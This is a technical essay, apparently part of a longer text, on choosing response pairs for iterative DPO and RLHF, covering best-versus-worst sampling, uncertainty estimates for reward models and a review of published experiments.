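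Recent work still pairs the best and worst samples. *InCo-DPO* (2025) uses the candidates with the maximum and minimum reward in all its experiments. DPO, which can train on such pairs, also remains in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese and English model whose developers used supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Other recent papers compare ways of choosing the pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven responses per prompt, at the minimum, the maximum and five points between them in the reward distribution, and trains a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selection rules under a fixed labelling budget and has a language model label the pairs after the rule has chosen them.

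### When choosing both responses keeps the guarantee

Dong and colleagues write that choosing the two policies jointly "enjoys the same theoretical guarantee" as the main-agent and enhancer design. This is true when the developer searches the confidence set for the two policies with the largest total uncertainty relative to each other. With high probability, the main agent and the optimal policy π⋆ both belong to the set, so their relative uncertainty is no larger than that of the chosen pair. The main agent's shortfall is at most β times its uncertainty relative to π⋆. The new comparisons come from the chosen pair, so the determinant argument shows that the pair's uncertainty must become small in some round. The main agent of that round is then nearly optimal, even though it generated neither of the compared responses.

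The joint choice can also be more efficient. No policy in the set is more uncertain relative to the main agent than Option II's enhancer. By the triangle inequality, the uncertainty between two policies in the set can be at most twice that between the enhancer and the main agent. A pair at that limit would provide about four times as much information per comparison.

The practical algorithm, however, maximizes the difference in estimated reward, and this can select a very different pair. Take the earlier matrix Σ with 100 and 4 on its diagonal, which records many comparisons on detail and few on candour, and let the estimated weights be θ̂ = (1, 0.1). Suppose sampling produces four responses:

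| Response | Detail | Candour | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The ranking rule pairs response 1 with response 4, which is the least informative of the six possible pairs. Their features differ by (0.8, 0), with a reward gap of 0.8 and an uncertainty of only 0.08. Responses 2 and 3 differ by (0, 0.6), with a reward gap of 0.06 and an uncertainty of 0.30. The other four pairs each have an uncertainty of about 0.155.

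If all four responses appear every time, the rule will always pick the same pair. After a million such comparisons, the uncertainty about responses 2 and 3 is still 0.30, and the estimated weight on candour is still 0.1, although 0.6 also fits the data. If 0.6 is correct, response 2 is better than response 3 by 0.36. At η = 0.1, and with equal probabilities under π₀, the optimal policy produces response 2 about 37 times as often as response 3, while the main agent produces it only 1.8 times as often. More rounds do not correct this, so the guarantee does not extend to ranking by reward.

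Chance sometimes prevents the failure. If the main agent produces the four responses equally often, eight samples lack response 1 or response 4 about 20% of the time, and the best and worst samples then differ in candour. With 16 samples, this happens only 2% of the time. By comparison, two random samples differ in candour 62.5% of the time. Increasing n makes the selection more predictable, which in this example removes most of the exploration.

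The example is unfavourable because the two extremes have exactly the same candour. For a more typical case, suppose that many features vary independently across the samples, each with a normal distribution. In any direction unrelated to the estimated reward, the best and worst of eight samples differ as much, on average, as two random samples do. Along the direction of the estimated reward, their expected squared difference is about 4.4 times that of two random samples. Best-versus-worst sampling then explores no less than random sampling, but all the additional information concerns the direction the estimated reward already favours.

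### Why a large reward gap guarantees little

Reward gap and uncertainty are not completely unrelated. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|⟨θ̂, z⟩| ≤ U(z) · √(θ̂ᵀ Σ θ̂),

so a pair's uncertainty is at least its estimated reward gap divided by √(θ̂ᵀ Σ θ̂). In the example, this square root is 10.0, and a pair with a gap of 0.8 must have an uncertainty of at least 0.08. Responses 1 and 4 have almost exactly this minimum.

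The minimum uncertainty falls as data accumulate. By the definition of Σ, θ̂ᵀ Σ θ̂ equals λ‖θ̂‖² plus the sum of the squared estimated reward gaps of all past pairs. After N comparisons with typical gap g, its square root is about g√N. A new pair with the same gap is then guaranteed to have an uncertainty of at least about 1/√N, or 0.004 after 60,000 pairs. The inequality therefore guarantees only as much uncertainty as would remain in a direction if all N past comparisons had tested that direction alone, which is the most thoroughly a direction can be tested.

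Early in training, the guarantee is stronger, and a wide reward gap is a reasonable sign that a comparison will be informative. Best-versus-worst sampling soon loses this advantage because it selects pairs with large gaps, each of which adds a large term to the sum.

### How far apart the extremes are

Best-of-n and worst-of-n can be far apart even though each is at a moderate distance from the main agent. To calculate the distance between them, we assume that scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, and that all n samples come from the same distribution. Let u be the fraction of the main agent's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random sample from the main agent, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and for the worst it has density n·(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹.

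The KL divergence of best-of-n from the main agent is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n samples. The average of log u for these samples is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n. By symmetry, worst-of-n is just as far from the main agent. For the divergence of best-of-n from worst-of-n, we need the average of

(n − 1) · [log u − log(1 − u)].

The average of log(1 − u) over best-of-n samples is −H(n), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the harmonic number. The divergence is therefore (n − 1)·(H(n) − 1/n) = (n − 1)·H(n − 1), which is about 18.2 for n = 8.

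The table gives the results of this calculation for several values of n. The last column shows the expected score gap between the best and worst samples when scores are normally distributed.

| Samples n | Divergence of either extreme from the main agent | Divergence between the extremes | Expected score gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 5.5 | 2.06 |
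| 8 | 1.20 | 18.2 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 49.8 | 3.53 |

The second column grows roughly with the logarithm of n, but the third grows faster than n. The two policies soon overlap little. For example, a response that outscores 90% of the main agent's responses is 9⁷, or nearly 5 million, times more probable under best-of-8 than under worst-of-8.

The relevant distance depends on which policy counts as the main agent. If the main agent is the DPO policy that supplies the samples, best-of-8 and worst-of-8 are both within 1.20 of it and can meet the condition for the confidence set. But Dong and colleagues describe best-of-8 as the first policy and worst-of-8 as the second. Measured from best-of-8, the KL penalty for moving to worst-of-8 at η = 0.1 is about 1.8, which exceeds the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. An upper limit on the distance to the main agent therefore shouldn't be quoted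 as a limit on the distance between best-of-8 and worst-of-8.

Gui and colleagues use the same constant in training. They prove that when the samples come from π₀, the log-ratio of best-of-n to π₀ is larger for the best sample than for the worst by (n − 1)·H(n − 1) on average. One part of their training loss pushes the difference between the model's log-ratios for these two samples towards this value, so that the model learns to imitate best-of-n with a single sample.

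Dong and colleagues' procedure always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, so DPO has no finite reward difference to fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response would sometimes win, which would keep the fitted difference finite. Without those wins, the loss for each pair keeps falling as the difference grows. Minimizing the loss therefore no longer gives the Gibbs policy for the reward model, and how far the policy moves depends partly on how long it is trained.

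### What a label on an extreme pair is worth

A wide reward gap also makes a human rater's label less informative. If the better response wins with probability p, the label's information, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2, and 0.018 when they differ by 4. At a gap of 4, the better response wins 98% of the time, and it takes about 14 labels to get as much information as one label on an evenly matched pair.

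The closest pair is not always best, because a large difference in a feature also helps a developer learn the weight on it. With one feature, the information about its weight is proportional to the squared reward gap times p(1 − p), which is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Xiong and colleagues assume, every gap is smaller than this, so a wider gap gives more information. A trained reward model's scores have no such limit, so a developer would need to check their scale before deciding that the best and worst samples are too far apart for human raters.

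A wide gap between two responses' proxy scores makes the proxy less likely to rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance across the responses to a prompt. If the developer compares two random samples, the higher-scoring one is actually worse 25% of the time. For the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight samples, this falls to about 4%. Requiring a minimum score gap would also make the labels more accurate, but if people were giving the labels, it would remove some of the most informative pairs.

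The calculation assumes that the proxy's errors are well behaved. If a few responses exploit a flaw in the proxy and get very high scores, drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of these responses will be selected as best. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study this problem for models that use best-of-n to answer users. They analyse a softer rule, which selects each of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(b · score). A large positive b gives the best sample, a large negative b gives the worst, and b = 0 gives a random one. They found that softer selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. A developer could build pairs the same way, using a positive b to select one response and a negative b to select the other, and could then adjust the margin by changing b instead of n.

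Best-versus-worst sampling is also simple and takes little compute. The developer generates a few more samples and scores each one once. The method doesn't require a second language model, a search over policies or an estimate of uncertainty.

### When one model both ranks and labels

Dong and colleagues use a fixed reward model both to choose the pair and to label the winning response. The labels add no information about human preferences beyond what the reward model already encodes, because anyone who has the model can compute them from the responses. If the reward model overrates long answers, 60,000 more labels from it will have the same bias.

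The pairs also shouldn't count towards Σ when a developer uses it to measure uncertainty about the human reward. Including them would increase the determinant and shrink the calculated uncertainty, but the true uncertainty would still depend only on the original human comparisons. The theorem's guarantee likewise applies to the reward that generates the labels, so a loop with a fixed proxy would at best find the optimal policy for the proxy, even with an ideal enhancer.

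Xiong and colleagues define online learning as learning that collects new human feedback during training. They classify methods that label new samples with a fixed reward model as offline, including PPO against a fixed reward. By that definition, the main experiments in *RLHF Workflow* are offline because they collect no new human feedback, although the samples come from the current policy and the paper calls the process online.

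Such a loop can still improve the policy. Both papers suggest that a reward model may generalize better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, so its labels on new responses can teach the policy something that direct training on the old data did not. The loop also makes the proxy's optimal policy easier to reach. One way to sample from that policy is rejection sampling, which draws responses from π₀ and keeps each one with probability exp(−(R − r)/η), where r is its score and R is the highest possible score. Xiong and colleagues calculate that when typical responses score 1 below the maximum and η = 0.1, only about one sample in 22,000 is kept. If the developer instead takes 11 steps, each with a slightly smaller KL coefficient than the last, about 40% are kept at each step. Iterative DPO benefits similarly, because each round samples from a policy that has already moved part of the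 way toward the optimum.

The choice of pairs can also speed up this computation. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses DPO with a separate parameter for each response. With uniform sampling, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With either of two mixed sampling schemes, convergence is quadratic, so each step roughly squares the error once it is small. A better sampler can therefore improve training even when its labels contain no new information about people's preferences.

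A developer with a small budget for human labels can let the reward model label the extreme pairs, where its ranking is most reliable, and should have people judge pairs whose reward difference is still uncertain given the existing human comparisons. In the example with four responses, people should compare responses 2 and 3. Ranking by reward would almost never select that pair, and the developer needs an estimate of uncertainty to see that it is useful.

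## Estimating uncertainty when the reward model is a neural network

In the example with four responses, finding the useful pair took one line of arithmetic because the features were two known numbers and Σ was a two-by-two matrix. A neural reward model computes its own features, and training changes them. If a developer stores Σ after one round and then retrains the whole model, a coordinate that used to track candour may now track length, so the stored matrix no longer describes what the comparisons tested. Rebuilding Σ after 200,000 comparisons means running 400,000 responses through the new model, and the next retraining makes it out of date again.

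The other obstacle is the size of Σ. Treating every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter network as a weight in a linear model, with the gradient of the reward as the feature vector, would give Σ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. For a final layer of width 4,096, Σ has about 17 million entries, which fit easily in memory. Practical methods therefore either apply the formula to the last layer or compare the predictions of several networks.

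### The linear formula on last-layer features

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, describes the last-layer method as a Bayesian regression. The weights θ start with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ. After training, a second Gaussian approximates the weights that remain plausible, and its inverse covariance is

H = λI + the sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over past comparisons,

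where p is the fitted probability that the first response wins. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), this is Σ. This factor is the information in each label, so comparisons with predictable outcomes add little. But the factors change whenever θ̂ changes, which means recomputing the whole sum. *RewardUQ* leaves them out for this reason, and H becomes Σ again. The shortcut is riskier after best-versus-worst sampling, because the wide-gap pairs then count for more information than their labels carried.

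The developer scores a candidate a′ against the main agent's response a by computing U(z), where z is the difference between their features. A simple enhancer would draw eight candidates from the main agent and send raters the one with the largest U. Choosing one of eight samples by any score keeps the KL divergence from the main agent at or below 1.20, so this enhancer has the same limit as best-of-8, which selects by reward instead of uncertainty.

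*RewardUQ* instead computes an uncertainty for each response separately, √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), and adds the two when it bounds a preference. The sum is a valid upper bound on the uncertainty of the difference, but a poor criterion for choosing which pairs to label. For example, after 99 comparisons of the earlier responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), Σ has 1 and 100 on its diagonal when λ = 1. The separate uncertainties add up to about 2.0, while the uncertainty of the difference is 0.1. Ranking by the sum would keep selecting this pair for labeling even though raters have largely settled how the two responses compare.

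The method needs one forward pass and one multiplication by a d-by-d matrix, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). At d = 4,096, the matrix step takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible next to the forward pass.

Its weakness is that it assumes the features are correct. If the network gives a real citation and an invented one the same features, U is zero, however little data there is. Freezing the network avoids the work of rebuilding Σ, but it also means later training can't teach the network to tell the two apart. *RewardUQ* tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a model already tuned as a reward model than from a general one. The last-layer method scored best in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads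 beat it on the UltraFeedback data.

### Disagreement among several reward models

An ensemble consists of K reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. Where the comparisons determine the reward, training pulls the members together. Elsewhere they keep some of their initial differences. For a candidate a′, member k predicts the reward difference

D_k = r_k(x, a′) − r_k(x, a),

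and the standard deviation of D₁, …, D_K estimates the pair's uncertainty.

Each ensemble member's reward for the main agent's response has to be subtracted from its reward for the candidate before the standard deviation is taken across members, because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a reward model. If three members give the main agent's response rewards of 1, 3 and 5 and the candidate rewards of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, the rewards for each response have a standard deviation of 2. But the difference is 0.5 for every member, so its standard deviation is 0.

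Disagreement is easier to use for ranking pairs than for measuring uncertainty. Suppose the members fit their weights by least squares, with a penalty of λ = 1 on the squared distance from their starting weights. In the example with 99 comparisons on detail and 3 on candour, the members' initial spread shrinks to 1/100 on detail and 1/4 on candour, while the linear formula gives 1/10 and 1/2. The ensemble ranks the two directions correctly but understates both uncertainties, because all members learn from the same noisy labels and share the resulting error. This matters if the developer applies the confidence-set condition, which depends on the size of the uncertainty as well as the order. Training each member on a different resample of the comparisons restores some of the missing spread.

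Small ensembles also give noisy variance estimates. With K members, the relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)) (Hahami et al.), which is 71% for five members and 14% for 100. Selecting the pair with the largest estimated variance amplifies this error, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. If 120 pairs were all equally uncertain and their estimates independent, the largest estimate would be three to four times the true variance with five members and about 1.4 times with 100.

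The compute an ensemble needs depends on what its members share. Fully separate models multiply the compute for training and scoring by K. Low-rank adapters reduce the number of trained parameters, but every member still needs its own forward pass. Small heads on one shared network need only a single pass, but any flaw in the network's features affects all of them. For developers who use DPO and have no separate reward model, *RewardUQ* describes a fourth version, which applies K random dropout masks just before the language model's output layer and measures the spread of the implied rewards η log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)).

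### Heads trained to output a spread

A developer can also train one network to output a spread along with its reward. Some reward models predict a mean and a variance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a small head on a language model to predict quantiles instead. Quantile regression fits each output with the loss

max(τ(y − q), (τ − 1)(y − q)),

where y is the observed score, q is the prediction and τ is the desired quantile. If τ is 0.9, guessing too low costs nine times as much as guessing too high by the same amount, so q settles where 90% of scores fall below it. The distance between a high and a low quantile serves as the uncertainty.

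A head that predicts a spread for each response's score adds almost no computation, but it has two problems as a guide for an enhancer. It doesn't show whether the errors in two responses' scores cancel, so the developer can only combine the separate spreads. It also tends to learn how much the scores vary rather than how uncertain the model is because of limited data. *RewardUQ* makes this second point about mean-and-variance models. If raters split evenly over two poems, a well-trained head will predict a wide spread even after thousands of judgements, and an enhancer that followed it would keep requesting labels for the poems.

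| Estimate | Score for candidate a′ against a | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer formula | √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) for the feature difference z | One matrix product per pair; rebuilding Σ if features change | Takes the features as correct |
| Ensemble of small heads | Standard deviation of the K reward differences | K small networks on one forward pass | Shared features; noise when K is small |
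| Ensemble of adapters or full models | Standard deviation of the K reward differences | K forward passes and K sets of trained weights | Usually affordable only for small K |
| Trained spread | Combined spreads of the two responses | One small head | Mixes rater noise with lack of data |

### A test with a 100-member ensemble

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran the main recent test of choosing response pairs by uncertainty. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The simulator scored both responses and sampled the winner from the Bradley–Terry probability.

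They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF draws both responses from the starting model, fits a reward model to all the labels, and then optimizes the policy against it.
- Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels at a time from its latest policy. After each collection it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting weights, using all labels so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of 64 prompts. For each prompt it samples 16 responses from the current policy and gets a label on two of them, chosen at random.
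- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but uses an ensemble to choose which two of the 16 responses to compare.

The ensemble has 100 members on one shared network. Each member's reward is the sum of a common estimate, the output of a small random network that stays fixed during training, and the output of a second small network trained on the labels. The fixed network makes the members differ at the start, and the trained network corrects its output where it doesn't fit the labels. For each of the 120 possible pairs, every member predicts the probability that the first response wins. The algorithm requests a label for the pair on which these probabilities have the largest variance.

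Using probabilities instead of rewards makes lopsided pairs less likely to be chosen. For small disagreements, the spread in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times the spread in reward, so the same disagreement about reward counts about one-fourteenth as much at a reward gap of 4 as at a gap of zero. Like the confidence set, this helps keep out clearly inferior responses, because they score low when paired with a good one. However, two inferior responses of similar quality can still score high together.

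Asghari and colleagues give two example pairs of a model's answers when asked for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the pair with the smallest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." They chose these pairs with the initial ensemble, before it had learned from any labels. The examples therefore show that the method separates different answers from paraphrases, but not that it tracks what is still uncertain after past labels.

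Both responses come from the current policy, which samples each token from its five most likely options, and the ensemble then picks the two jointly. Neither comes from a policy that only exploits, and the current policy resembles the main agent only in being the one the developer keeps. The most similar method in the theory jointly chooses the two policies with the largest relative uncertainty, and the guarantee still holds if the search covers the confidence set. Here the search covers only 16 samples from the current policy, so it will miss rare responses.

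*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the division of labour between a main agent and an enhancer. Its algorithm has an option for paid annotators that picks the second response whose comparison with the first has the largest variance. The first response maximizes a reward function drawn at random from the plausible ones, so it explores too.

### The reported savings and what they isolate

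Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels with exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF. They fitted a curve of the form 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rate after n labels and extrapolated both curves, the offline one to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they had tested.

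The projection is sensitive to the exponents. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.5 times as large, with the same starting point, the saving at a million labels would be about 70 times. The thousandfold figure, unlike the measured tenfold one, depends on two power laws continuing far beyond the data.

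The tenfold saving also combines the effects of several changes. The offline baseline lacks both the frequent updates and what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Their policy update raises or lowers a response's probability according to its predicted chance of winning minus one half, and the nudge adds a small positive constant to that signal. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed.

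The comparison with online RLHF comes much closer to isolating the effect of how pairs are chosen. The two algorithms differ in how they pick two of the 16 responses and in the reward model's head, which is a small network in one and linear in the other. Asghari and colleagues say that the larger head did not help the other algorithms. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring a large gain, but the headline saving doesn't measure exploration's contribution separately.

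The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's flaws would count as better. The Bradley–Terry model also holds exactly by construction. Training keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights instead of π₀, so it doesn't optimize J, and the guarantee for the two-policy design doesn't apply.

### When informative pairs make poor training data

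Two years earlier, an overlapping team had found that the same largest-variance rule, which they call infomax, needed more labels than double Thompson sampling to reach high win rates. Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from the ensemble and compares the best response under each. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed, sampled 100 candidates per prompt, and learned only a reward model. They suggest that infomax may use labels to refine the estimate for a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor, which is the waste that the confidence set is meant to prevent. The 2026 experiments used fewer candidates, drawn from an improving policy, which may have kept most bad responses out of the pool.

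Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a sharper failure in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 language models, chose pairs by several rules, had another model judge them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results with DPO. Random pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, while infomax pairs raised it by only 0.016. Choosing pairs with the largest plausible quality gap raised it by 0.120. For training a reward model, infomax and random pairs did about equally well (0.297 and 0.278, a difference below the paper's 0.02 threshold for significance), and the quality-gap rule again did better (0.339).

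Part of the explanation may be their version of infomax, which adds the separate uncertainties of the two responses and so has the flaw described above. The larger difference is that DPO trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, and a pair of similar quality gives it a weak and noisy signal, no matter how informative the label is about the reward. Asghari and colleagues use the uncertain pair to train the reward model, but their policy updates also include the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. A developer who wants an uncertainty-seeking enhancer should probably also choose the pairs to label separately from the pairs used to train the policy.

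### Adding optimism to the training loss

Three methods from 2024, XPO (Xie et al.), SELM (Zhang et al.) and VPO (Cen et al.), avoid estimating uncertainty. They add a term to the training loss that favours rewards under which a high value is achievable. They use no second policy. The trained policy itself moves towards less familiar responses and can generate both responses in a pair.

For a reward function r, the best achievable KL-regularized value at a prompt is η log Z(x). An optimistic fit therefore minimizes the usual comparison loss minus κ · η log Z(x), averaged over prompts, where κ sets the strength of the bonus. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this formula, taken literally, leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. Because the level of the reward is again undetermined, the fit can increase the bonus by raising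 every reward at a prompt equally, which does not change the policy. They also show that with several other divergences in place of KL, the bonus favours responses that π₀ already gives often.

The working versions escape this problem by fixing the level. If the average reward must be zero over responses from some fixed policy, the Gibbs formula gives

η log Z(x) = −η · E[log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x))],

with the average over that fixed policy's responses. Raising the bonus now means making those responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others. VPO does this with its calibration policy, and XPO and SELM do it with responses from π₀. The criticism therefore applies to the general formula more than to the losses in use, and Li and colleagues themselves treat the practical versions as special cases of their repair.

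The General Exploratory Bonus must raise a response's probability more strongly the rarer the response has been under past policies, with π₀ used as a proxy for those policies. One bonus that satisfies this condition under the KL penalty is −π(a|x), averaged over responses from π₀. The method applies the bonus only to rejected responses so that it doesn't reduce the probability of preferred ones.

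These losses need no ensemble or extra samples, but they favor responses that are rare under π₀ instead of responses whose rewards are uncertain. A rare response gets the same bonus after a thousand comparisons as it did before any, and only the ordinary loss reflects the labels. The bonus also distorts the policy that the developer intends to keep, whereas in the two-policy design the main agent still maximizes the estimated objective.

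The gains were modest on general prompts. In tests on Llama 3 8B, with a reward model as judge, ordinary iterative DPO beat the starting model 73.1% of the time. XPO and VPO did slightly worse, SELM reached 74.2%, and three forms of the new bonus reached 74.3% to 75.0%. The gains were larger on mathematics problems selected for difficulty. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. After training on the remaining 12,000, the model solved 56.9% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts with DPO and about 62% with the bonus, averaged over three benchmarks. This fits the expectation that exploration helps most where π₀ rarely gives a correct answer.

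### Testing an estimator on stored labels

An uncertainty estimate is useful to an enhancer if it predicts which comparisons will change the refitted reward. The usual tests don't measure this. *RewardUQ* checks whether confident predictions are correct and whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* checks prediction errors on the half of the test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Because noisy cases are hard to predict, an estimator that only detects rater noise could do well on both tests and still choose comparisons that add no information about the reward.

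The linear model shows what a better test should measure. Let v be the feature difference of a pair whose reward difference matters, such as two responses that the main agent often gives. One new comparison with feature difference z lowers U(v)² by

(vᵀΣ⁻¹z)² / (1 + U(z)²).

In a Bayesian linear model with noise of variance one, this is also the expected squared change in the predicted reward difference for v. In the earlier example, U(v)² falls from 0.25 to 0.20 if both pairs differ by one unit in candour, and doesn't fall if z differs only in detail. With an ensemble, the covariance between the members' predictions for the two pairs replaces vᵀΣ⁻¹z.

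A developer can run the test on stored labels. The developer holds back several thousand comparisons, scores them with the estimator, and refits the reward model three times from the same starting point. One refit adds the most uncertain held-back pairs, another adds an equal number of random pairs, and the third adds the pairs with the largest feature differences. The developer then measures how much each refit changes the predicted reward differences on a fixed set of pairs from the main agent, and compares this with the change from using a different random seed alone. If the uncertain pairs change the predictions no more than the pairs with large feature differences do, a plain distance between embeddings would work as well for the enhancer and take less computation.

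## What the experiments show and how a run goes wrong

The original experiments on this design, from 2023 and 2024, did not estimate uncertainty. Their second policies were the fixed reference policy π₀, the best of eight samples, and the worst of eight samples.

### The original runs

Xiong and colleagues first tested Option I by training a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human raters. The hybrid run began with 25,000 offline comparisons and added 52,000 over three rounds, with π₀ as the second policy. Offline DPO got all 77,000 of its comparisons at the start, so both methods used the same number of labels. On held-out prompts, the hybrid run reached an average UltraRM score of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO and 0.27 for supervised fine-tuning.

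UltraRM supplied the labels and graded the results, so a policy that exploited its flaws would look better. GPT-4 provided a separate check on 100 prompts, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as a half. On prompts like those used in training, the hybrid model had 42 wins, 13 losses and 45 ties against offline DPO, a score of 0.65. On prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, the paper reports a score of 0.59, but its counts of 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties give 0.52.

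The same three counts appear for another method, whose reported score is 0.52, so the hybrid model's counts are probably a copying error. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.034, so a score of 0.59 would be a fairly clear advantage over offline DPO, but 0.52 would be no detectable difference.

The second experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and used the best of eight samples as the second policy. Xiong and colleagues evaluated the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. After three rounds, the model won 30.49% of the comparisons. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses, was 24.17%. The 34.79% in the paper's introduction comes from a later version with a stronger reward model and a filtered, enlarged prompt set.

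Dong and colleagues paired the best and worst of eight samples when they trained Llama 3 8B. The length-controlled win rate was 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after three rounds of iteration. On six academic benchmarks, the iterated model stayed within 1.4 points of the offline one, so the gain was mainly in conversation.

| Starting model | Second policy | Measure | Offline DPO | After three rounds |
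|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-LLaMA 3B | Fixed π₀ | UltraRM score | 2.15 | 2.67 |
| Zephyr 7B | Best of 8 | Length-controlled win rate | 13.1% | 24.17% |
| Llama 3 8B | Worst of 8, against best of 8 | Length-controlled win rate | 22.5% | 31.3% |

The 13.1% is Dong and colleagues' figure for Zephyr-7B-beta, the public model that the Zephyr project trained with offline DPO.

### Where those gains come from

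Each of these experiments compares fresh data with fixed data. None compares an uncertainty-seeking enhancer with a simpler second policy, so the gains are evidence for iteration rather than for the enhancer. Asghari and colleagues come much closer to testing exploration, because they compare randomly chosen pairs with pairs chosen by uncertainty.

New labels don't explain the whole gain either. Xiong and colleagues also tested their stepwise version of rejection sampling, which generates new responses but labels them with a reward model trained on the offline data. It scored 2.59 on UltraRM without any new UltraRM labels, beating offline DPO by 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the hybrid run. On the unfamiliar prompts, GPT-4 scored this method at 0.60, at least as high as the hybrid run. New responses therefore seem to have mattered more than new labels in this experiment.

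The choice of reward model can matter as much as iteration. When Dong and colleagues used their own reward model, iteration raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.8 points, from 22.5% for their offline DPO model to 31.3%. Repeating the iterative procedure with UltraRM instead lowered the win rate by 10.6 points to 20.7%, below that of the offline model.

Comparing checkpoints within the hybrid run gives better evidence that the rounds themselves helped. Xiong and colleagues plotted UltraRM score against KL divergence from the starting model, π₀, for checkpoints from each round. Later rounds scored higher at the same divergence, so the improvement didn't come only from moving further from π₀.

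### Changing only the pair

*Finding the Sweet Spot* is the most detailed study of pair selection. In its main experiments, each model had one round of DPO training on its own responses, with one pair per prompt and a separate reward model to rank the samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 23.8%. Training on the best and worst of two samples per prompt, which is the same as labeling a random pair, raised the win rate to 31.9%. Training on the best and worst of five raised it to 45.2%. Three other models also did better with five samples than with two, by 0.9 to 9 points.

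Larger samples eventually hurt. The win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 46.9% with 20 samples, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. To find out why, the researchers selected responses near fixed points in each prompt's score distribution, measured in standard deviations (SD) from the mean. These are some of their results with 400 samples:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
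|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 42.0% |
| Best | 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% |
| Best | 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% |
| Best | At the mean | 48.2% |
| Best | 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% |
| Best | 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 2 SD below the mean | 50.7% |

The trouble comes from using the worst response as the rejected one. Replacing it with a response 2 SD below the mean gained 7 points, while making the preferred response less extreme changed little. Sampling error on 805 prompts is between one and two points, and each figure comes from one training run, so the differences in the table are too small to rank the choices of rejected response between the mean and 2 SD below it.

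This result is also relevant to the choice between the two best-of-n designs. A response at the mean resembles an ordinary sample from the main agent, so the fourth row is close to pairing the main agent with a best-of-n enhancer, as in the Zephyr run. With 400 samples, this setup did 6 points better than best-versus-worst sampling. The study has no such comparison at n = 8.

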